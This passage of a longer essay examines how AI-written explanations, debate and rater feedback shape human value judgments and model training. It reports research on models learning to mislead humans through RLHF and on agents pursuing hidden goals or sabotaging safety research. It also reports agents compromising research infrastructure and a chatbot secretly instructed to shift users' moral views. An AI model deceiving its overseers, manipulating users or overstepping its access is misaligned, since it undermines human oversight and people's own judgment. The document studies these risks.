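Calling a fanatic's considered values wrong assumes some standard beyond what he would endorse. Moral realists believe such a standard exists, because they think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a person could reflect perfectly well by her own standards and still be mistaken about how bad a serious harm is, and so could the whole panel.

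Realism makes errors possible but doesn't provide a way to detect them. It also raises the question of why human moral intuitions should be accurate. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that make them unreliable. For example, people may react more strongly to one vivid injury than to hundreds of unanswered questions because such reactions helped their ancestors survive. That explanation gives no evidence that the injury matters more. They argue that this is a problem for aligning AI with human values on many views about what morality is, not just realism.

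Many anti-realists think value judgments can be mistaken, even though they deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. A member is wrong by her own standards if she votes for B because she misread the number of harms, contradicted herself, or followed a recommendation she would have rejected on reflection. But if one member settles on 300 answers per harm and another on 500, and both know the facts and have thought carefully, an anti-realist can accept that neither has made a mistake. A realist who thinks there is a single correct rate must conclude that at least one of them is mistaken.

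Realists and anti-realists also interpret agreement differently. Suppose 90 percent of people in a deliberative poll settle on a rate above 375. A realist can treat this as some evidence that the correct rate is above 375, if people reached their views independently and human intuition is a decent guide to the moral facts. An anti-realist learns what most of these people value, but has no reason to think the other 10 percent are wrong.

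## Which ways of presenting a tradeoff help people judge it?

The developer can choose how the panel receives the facts and arguments, even though it can't look up the right verdict. It could have two AIs argue for opposite versions, supply evidence without a recommendation, ask members for their own verdict before showing them the AI's, or give them pages from several AIs. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on questions with known answers, and much less on conflicts between values.

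### Two AIs arguing for opposite answers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to compete for a human judge's approval. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs advising a judge on where to go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a faster passport service takes two weeks. The judge never hears arguments about beaches or air fares. But if both AIs are good at predicting what would change the judge's mind, the line of argument they choose is evidence of how those other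 arguments would have ended.

The case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The medical page shows why that could be true. Checking "Version A contributed to no other serious harms" takes up to 500 hours, but if an opposing AI has found a seventh harm, it can link to the conversation, which takes three minutes to read. For disputed totals, Irving and colleagues describe a halving procedure. The challenger says which half of the conversations contains the error, the other AI has to give separate counts for the two parts of that half, and they repeat this until one conversation is left for the judge to read. Starting from 10,000 conversations, this takes 14 halvings.

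In an early test, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognized 59.4 percent of digits from random pixels. When an honest AI and a lying AI chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest AI won 88.9 percent of the time.

All of this assumes there is a true answer that the honest side can reveal. Once both AIs agree on the counts, the panel's remaining question is whether avoiding one serious harm is worth giving up 375 answers, which no conversation can settle. Without a known answer, researchers can't check whether a debate reached the right one, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends starting with questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Newer work on training models through debate also uses such questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026),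 the judge is instructed to decide only whether one debater's original answer is correct.

### Debates about facts, with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Half of the participants had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had skeptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

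Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With the single adviser, their accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, although they were still overconfident.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The study had 507 participants across five conditions. It used obscure scientific and technological topics so that about half of the participants would start with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single adviser raised confidence but not accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

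There were only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers counted votes and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent after. This suggests that the medical panel's members should vote separately before discussing anything.

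In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, raters who saw a debate, with one AI case for "accurate" next to another for "inaccurate", did no better than raters without help. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and the two cases together were twice as long as any other form of help, so raters may have ignored them. Raters also couldn't ask questions, but that is a less likely cause, because Carro's participants only read finished debates and still improved.

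### Debates about values

The main experiment on subjective questions is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four models debated 145 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates. The researchers had first asked each model for its own view several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that each model answered consistently.

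All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favored. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder, since a model that argues against its own view is in a sense lying. On a value question, though, this result is concerning. If the developer uses two copies of a model that favors version B, the copy arguing for B will tend to win, and the panel would move toward the model's values while believing it had heard a fair debate. Members might not notice any difference in the quality of the arguments, either. When another AI compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

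In the 2025 experiment, when the researchers described the judge's character to a model and let it choose its side, it often dropped its own view for one the judge would like. The developer should therefore assign the sides in a debate. Otherwise, both AIs may argue for what the panel already thinks. When debaters took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing. Having both AIs write at the same time, and swapping the order of their arguments for half of the readers, would deal with that advantage.

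The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also picked the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of the debates where both AIs wrote at once, regardless of who was arguing. Its own leaning may therefore have mattered more than what the debaters wrote. The experiment had no human judges, and people might be more or less open to argument than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers can partly test such debates without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of job applications. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a callback, but most people agree that the decision shouldn't depend on whether a name sounds white or African American, so researchers can test whether debate reduces that dependence. Similarly, the panel's verdict shouldn't depend on which AI wrote the case for A or whose case came first.

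Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, test whether a model can defend its verdict, whatever that verdict is. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument in each response and prompted the model that made it with the standard critical questions for that type. Two judge models then scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient. The method caught contradictions and false premises. It could show that "serious harm cannot be undone" was a bad argument if the patients had recovered. But good arguments for A and for B could both pass, so the panel would still have to choose between them.

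For the panel, the main benefit of debate may be that it brings out missing facts. An AI arguing for B gains by pointing out that all four of A's extra harms happened to teenagers, which a single summary might leave out. The other AI might then suggest giving A to adults and B to teenagers. That reply would lose under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. To keep debates short, a debater that abandons its original answer loses, even if the judge would love the new one. A developer looking for the best choice should let debaters propose new options.

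### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also compared several less adversarial ways to help raters. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different raters different combinations of these parts. They looked at the sentences where the AI was least confident, which people had judged better than the AI had.

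Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's verdict, did better than raters without help. They were right 79.3 percent of the time when the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, raters who saw them did worse than people with no help, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also made people rely too much on wrong verdicts. This happened even though raters had read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken.

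The quotations no longer made a clear difference after the rater pool had more practice, when unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered accuracy on the hardest sentences. A developer can't test a page design once and assume it will still suit the same panel a year later.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a broader version of this design, called evaluative AI. The system can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. The person picks a possibility to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. A member of the medical panel might ask, "Is version A safe for teenagers?" The AI would link to the four harms as evidence against safety and to conversations in which A helped teenagers as evidence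 for it.

Tests of Miller's idea have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that showing people evidence for and against each possibility, instead of a recommendation, made them more accurate and less reliant on the AI, although they ignored good help slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that the same approach made people slower without improving their decisions, and that many of them only skimmed the evidence.

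The questions in all these experiments had right answers. Value tradeoffs add a further reason to withhold the verdict, because Jain and colleagues consider people more accurate than AI about human preferences by definition. The trolley experiment also supports withholding it, since advice without reasons swayed people about as much as advice with reasons.

A page without a recommendation can still favor one version, because the AI chooses the evidence. If it lists five points for A and two for B, readers could think A is stronger, even if one of B's points matters more than everything else on the page. The AI can list patients who recovered and patients who didn't, but it can't find a quotation that shows how much a recovery matters. To avoid presenting a value judgment as a finding, the developer could ask the AI for the facts that people with different priorities would want to know.

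### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation use checklists for this, and some doctors must name an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. With AI advice, the simplest version is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

Jain and colleagues credit Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with showing that forcing people to think analytically can reduce overreliance on AI. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

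Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much like effortful thinking. If that holds generally, forcing designs may be least helpful to panel members who dislike effortful thinking, although those members need the most help.

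People can also easily give up a view they have recorded. Rahman's judges all committed to an answer before they heard from an AI. In 140 sessions, a judge started with the correct answer and a lone adviser argued against it. By the end, the judge was still right in only 49.3 percent of these sessions.

The same thing happens with moral views. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people to judge two trolley dilemmas and then showed them a ChatGPT argument for the opposite view. Of these people, 32 percent reversed their judgment in the dilemma where a switch diverts the trolley, and 37 percent did in the one where a man is pushed off a footbridge. People who had been less confident were more likely to reverse, but general trust in AI made no clear difference.

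No comparison group judged twice without a counterargument, so some of these people might have switched anyway. In the kidney study, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, which suggests ordinary inconsistency explains part of the effect but not all of it. People answered on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so a reversal could be as small as a move from 3 to 4.

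Changes in people's moral judgments after talking to a chatbot can last at least two weeks. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to push high ratings down and low ratings up. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot barely moved.

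Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again, which would look like successful persuasion here. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't realize how much it had influenced them.

A first verdict is still useful because the developer can compare it with the final one. Suppose six of ten members choose A before they see the AI's recommendation of B, and two choose A afterward. From the final vote alone, the developer would see a large majority for B. With both votes, the developer can ask the four who switched what changed their minds, and check whether they learned a fact or just went along with the recommendation.

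Members need to see the counts and the linked conversations before they can judge sensibly. They could then write down a break-even rate and a vote before reading the AI's arguments. The extra time is trivial for a panel of ten, but it matters more for raters who produce training data. If the first verdict takes one extra minute, 10,000 comparisons take another 167 hours, so a developer may prefer to collect first verdicts on only a sample.

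### Explanations from several AIs

Pages from several AIs protect the panel against one AI's omissions only if the others don't leave out the same things. AIs from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they may tend to make the same omissions even if their developers never spoke to each other.

The effect of shared habits can be put into a formula. Suppose again that each AI has a 50 percent chance of leaving out the teenagers, and let s be the chance that shared training makes all of them treat this fact alike, so that they all include it or all omit it. Otherwise, they decide independently. Then

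chance that all n pages omit it = s × 0.5 + (1 − s) × 0.5ⁿ.

With four pages and s at 0.5, the chance that nobody on the panel learns about the teenagers is about 28 percent, four and a half times what it would be if the AIs were fully independent. Adding pages soon stops helping, because even a hundred would leave the chance at 25 percent. Lowering it further requires reducing s, for example by having an ordinary database query count patients by age.

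The nearest experimental evidence is about AIs judging debates, not explaining options to people. Carro and colleagues (2026) set up panels of seven AI judges, gave some of them false background beliefs and had them discuss factual questions. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent after discussion, a difference that could be due to chance. In panels that mixed five models from three companies, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

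In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in mixed panels. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three, so variety seems to matter more than size. But the judges in mixed panels also had different invented personalities, and the researchers can't say whether the personalities or the different models caused the improvement.

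AIs from different companies may agree on values more than their separate origins suggest. The four models in the 2025 debate experiment came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. A reader would therefore learn little more from three pages that all recommended obeying the law than from one.

So the panel should use several AIs to collect facts, not to count recommendations. If only one of the four pages mentions the teenagers, everyone still learns about them, and members can confirm it in the transcripts. The developer could merge the pages into one list of every fact in any of them and leave out the recommendations. The list would be longer than any single page, though, and Jain's debate condition suggests that raters may stop reading when they get too much text.

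### Testing the designs on a value tradeoff

The developer can compare designs even though it doesn't know which version is better. It could randomly vary which version the AI recommends, as in the Anthropic trial, and also vary whether readers vote before they see the recommendation. Suppose the recommendation moves support for A by 40 points among people who read it immediately and by 25 points among people who voted first. Voting first would have reduced the recommendation's influence by 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, the experiment would need about 350 readers in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all.

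A smaller effect is not always an improvement, because readers who ignored the page would show no effect. The developer could check for this by adding a fact that should matter to some readers. Suppose some readers said they would count harm to a teenager double. If they don't respond to learning that all four extra harms happened to teenagers, the design has made them harder to influence without helping them judge.

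## Can judgments made this way guide the training of later models?

When the medical panel's vote becomes training data, it shapes the next assistant, and a related model may write the page for the next panel. A mistake about how much harm matters could then pass from one generation of models to the next and grow.

### Where people's values enter

AI agents now do much of the work of building new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports later figures from the company. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose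 from 13 to 35 percent.

People still make the large decisions. High-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says its staff choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, a value tradeoff that gave up progress for safety. But the agents have a 79 percent success rate on monitoring training runs, compared with 25 percent on code for serving models, so the people deciding on the next pause may learn what happened in a run from an agent's account.

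Some value judgments enter training as written rules. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model meant to follow a document its developers call the Public AI Constitution. Experts edited or rewrote the model's answers to fit the document, and the developers trained the model to prefer each revised answer to its original. Three other models rewrote more answers to provide further examples, and an AI judge removed outdated or evasive rewrites. Rules like these seldom specify how many answers are worth one serious harm. "Avoid serious harm, and answer whenever you can" is as consistent with 300 answers per harm as with 5,000. An expert who edits an answer about drug doses has to choose a number in between, and where no expert reviews the answer, the models' rewrites determine that number.

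Raters make the same kind of choice whenever they prefer a cautious response to a fuller one, and so do people who approve a report on how a new model differs from the old one. Suppose agents test the medical assistant's successor and report, "The new version answers 6 percent more questions about drug doses, with no increase in serious harms." Whoever approves that report accepts any downsides of the extra answers, even if the report leaves out that most of them went to teenagers.

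### Training for approval

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the most developed argument that such approvals can go badly wrong. The team, from AISI, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal to train AI on people's answers about values. They examine a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next AI safe. The plan ends in a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

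Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a bus in a picture, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Supervision is harder when human judgment is systematically flawed, as it is when deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can count on the same correction, because researchers might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous AI.

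Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. In an invented example, an AI makes 20 errors per 100 reports. Ten are arithmetic slips, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and ten are omissions, which they catch 10 percent of the time. If training reduces each type in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, one slip and nine omissions remain. The number of errors reviewers find per 100 reports falls from ten to about two, but the number they miss falls only from ten to about eight. A developer that counted only the errors its reviewers found would greatly overestimate the improvement.

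That example generously assumes that training never adds errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early demonstration with small models, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback or a stand-in for it raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

Bowkis and colleagues expect other problems to be worse in AI research than in human research. Agents make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for anyone to follow. Finally, agents' errors are correlated, like the verdicts of panels that all consult one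 model. Ten papers on a model's safety may all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

### From safety evidence to value choices

Part of this argument applies only to safety evidence. Whether a model has a hidden goal is a question of fact, even if nobody can observe the answer, so an estimate of 2 percent can be too low. The panel's rate of exchange can be too low in the same sense only if there is a moral fact about what the rate should be. Combining ten uncertain papers into one probability is also a problem of evidence, with no exact counterpart in deciding how much a harm matters.

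The point about approval does apply to values. A report that makes a tradeoff look easy will probably be approved more often than one that makes it look hard. If developers train on approvals, later reports may tend to omit the facts that would have made people hesitate, even without any intent to hide them. The reviewer then misses a value-relevant feature, which is an ordinary factual error. Her rate of 375 answers per harm may match what she believes, but she is applying it to a situation she has misunderstood.

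A developer can't learn from experience which weight is right, and experience may even push the weight in one direction. A patient whom the assistant harmed can complain or sue, while someone it turned away may never learn what the answer would have been, so a developer that listened only to complaints would keep raising the weight on harm.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly, and both are harder to apply to values. One is to train on related tasks that people judge well and rely on the skill carrying over. For the medical assistant, these could be tradeoffs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as one death against five unanswered questions about vitamins. But models with rates of 300 and 500 answers per harm disagree only on cases between those rates, such as the panel's own case at 375, so the easy cases can't be used to distinguish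 them.

The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still need judgment, and that existing methods, including debate, provide no way to recombine correlated parts. Breaking up the panel's decision would settle the facts, but it would be as hard as before to judge how much of one value to trade for another.

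### Describing what raters reward

AI-written text can also help people supervise training by showing them what their own ratings teach a model. A reward model can predict which response a rater will pick, but it doesn't explain why. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning thousands of ratings into short, readable descriptions.

The researchers first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes what distinguishes the two responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs,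 and the researchers discard the description if the results don't match the feature. Last, they estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

Applied to seven public datasets, the method revealed preferences that few developers would want to teach. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the strongest cases involved refusals of toxic requests. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead lowered that chance by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training one model on opposite answers to the same value question.

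A description can be accurate and still suggest the wrong conclusion. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that stressed sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the center or left of politics. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in conversations where it matters.

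The medical developer could put each description to its panel. For "Raters prefer answers that don't tell the patient to see a doctor," the panel might read some of the pairs behind the description, then accept the preference for colds and reject it for chest pain. Rejecting a preference can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues reversed the ratings on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25, and its other abilities did not decline. The researchers themselves decided that this preference was bad. Few people would disagree with them about toxic requests, but a developer that rejected preferences about religion or politics this way would be overruling its raters on a question of values.

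The descriptions account for only part of raters' preferences. They capture about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieves, and they show correlations with ratings, not causes. About 60 percent of the explanations that raters wrote matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33 percent for features picked at random. The method found more than one and a half times as many reliable preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier attempt to extract readable principles from ratings. But no such method can find a preference that the data could not reveal. If both responses in every pair send the patient to a doctor, the ratings can't show whether raters want that.

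People can also correct descriptions of their own values, with mixed results. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), participants each made 20 choices, either in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses at what they cared about, such as privacy or tradition, and kept or removed each one. In the dilemmas, these corrections improved the accuracy of predictions about the person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points. With films they made no clear difference, yet people preferred the summaries based on their corrections. So a panel's approval of a description of its values is weak evidence that the description is right. The developer should check whether the description predicts verdicts that weren't used to produce it.

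### A toy model of drift

A simple calculation shows how deference could turn a small error into a large one over several generations. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real models. Let h be the weight that people would put on a value without AI help, and w the weight in the current model. When people judge with that model's help, a share d of their verdict comes from the model and the rest from themselves. Each generation also adds an error b, perhaps because its reports play down one kind of harm. The next model learns the resulting verdict:

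w_next = (1 − d)h + d(w + b).

Subtracting h from both sides gives the gap between the model and the people, g = w − h:

g_next = d(g + b).

The gap stops changing when g_next equals g, which happens at

g = db / (1 − d).

At d = 0.5 the gap settles at b, because the people's own judgment still makes up half the verdict. At d = 0.72 it settles at about 2.6b. At d = 1 their own judgment no longer counts, so the gap grows by b every generation without limit. The 0.72 is only a guess at how much a panel would defer, because it comes from the 72-point effect in Anthropic's trial, which concerned methods of analysis and not moral values.

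Suppose people would weigh one serious harm as equal to 400 answers, the first model agrees with them, and each generation's error lowers the weight by 20. The next models would then have these weights:

| Generation | d = 0.5 | d = 0.72 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 386 | 380 |
| 3 | 383 | 368 | 340 |
| 5 | 381 | 359 | 300 |
| 10 | 380 | 350 | 200 |
| Eventually | 380 | 349 | no limit |

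People with a weight of 400 should choose version B, because the break-even rate is 375. With d at 0.5, the model's weight always stays above 375, so it keeps choosing version B. With d at 0.72, the weight falls below 375 in the third generation and the model switches to version A, although no step changed the weight by more than 15 answers.

Reducing deference helps most when deference is high. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the eventual gap from 9b to 4b, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the gap only from b to about 0.7b. Halving the error halves the gap at any level of deference.

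In this mathematical model, the error has the same size and direction every time. If it were random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 20, much of it would cancel out. The typical gap would settle at about 12 answers for d = 0.5 and 21 for d = 0.72, but at d = 1 it would keep growing, to about 63 after ten generations. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about approval is a reason to expect errors mostly in one direction. The calculation also treats a value as a single number, deference as constant, and each AI model as learning only from its own predecessor. In practice, AI models also train on one another's outputs, as *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes, so a developer with a careful panel could still inherit another company's error.

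The most important assumption is that h stays fixed. The experiment in which brief chatbot conversations changed people's moral ratings for at least two weeks suggests that it may not. Suppose people's unaided weight moves a tenth of the way toward the model's weight each generation. With d at 0.5 and the same error of 20, the gap settles at about 17 answers, smaller than before, so a developer who tracked only the gap would think alignment had improved. But both weights keep falling. People's own weight falls by about 1.7 answers per generation indefinitely, and drops below 375 after 17 generations.

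The equation can't tell this kind of drift from a change of mind that the model ought to follow.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct check is to have a comparison panel judge some of the same cases without AI-written text. Its verdicts estimate h, and the difference from the assisted panel's verdicts shows how far the AI's text has moved people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that unaided people notice things that assisted people miss. It reports judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent with this help and 62.5 percent without it. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups of three were right 36.7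 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent for assisted groups.

The researchers did not assign people to these conditions in a way that proves the help caused the drop, and value tradeoffs have no known answers. Still, the pattern suggests that an assisted panel can look as good as an unaided one on average while correcting the AI less. A second AI would be a weaker substitute for the unaided people, because Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's.

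Unaided panels take a lot of time. Ten members who each read 200 conversations would need a total of 100 hours. A random sample would probably miss the serious harms, so the developer would have to hand-pick conversations that include them, along with a set of unanswered questions. Whoever picks these also influences the verdict. Members without AI help may also know less, so a difference between the panels could mean that the AI's page informed people rather than misled them. Giving the unaided panel time with doctors and patients would make the comparison fairer but add more hours.

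The comparison also fails if both panels share the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about raters under prolonged strain, points out that a test set from the same raters hides any bias they share. People who have read one model's explanations every working day for three years may still be influenced by them even when the developer takes them away. Statistical corrections have the same limit. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI rater's bias as any departure from human preferences, so an AI would appear unbiased if the humans had adopted its preferences.

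Fixed older judgments can protect against a drift in h. The developer keeps a set of verdicts that people reached before the current models existed, and either tests each new model against them or mixes them into its training. In the toy model, if a fifth of the training signal comes from old verdicts at the original weight of 400, the gap settles at 4b, or 80 answers, even with complete deference. Without the old verdicts, it would grow forever. A gap of 80 answers is still enough to move the model from version B to version A, so a fifth would not protect this decision.

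Old verdicts are easy to keep, but they preserve old mistakes. A panel from 1960 might well have let doctors hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient, and a model held to its verdicts would still allow this, even though most people now welcome the change to telling patients. Old cases also don't cover new situations, such as an assistant that can order drugs itself. It therefore seems better for the developer to look into why a new panel departs from old verdicts than to treat those verdicts as a standard.

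Audits address the error b at its source. An auditor takes a report that people have already approved, goes back to the conversations or experiments behind it, and looks for facts that would have changed the verdict. If 2 percent of reports omit such a fact, an auditor who checks 150 at random has a 95 percent chance of examining at least one report with an omission. At three hours per report, this takes 450 hours, and the auditor still has to recognize the omission. For large bodies of research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an aid that would leave people less to read. One agent would condense the research into a few new outputs, which would score well if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. For a value tradeoff, though, the outputs could pass this test without mentioning the patients' ages if both agents considered the ages unimportant.

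Training on what the audits find would fix those errors quickly, but it would also create the same problem that ordinary review had before, because training would remove the omissions that auditors notice and leave the ones they miss. The developer can avoid this by keeping some audits out of training and using them only to measure how often reports mislead people. The developer would then know about some errors and not train on them, which will be hard to defend if one of them later harms a patient.
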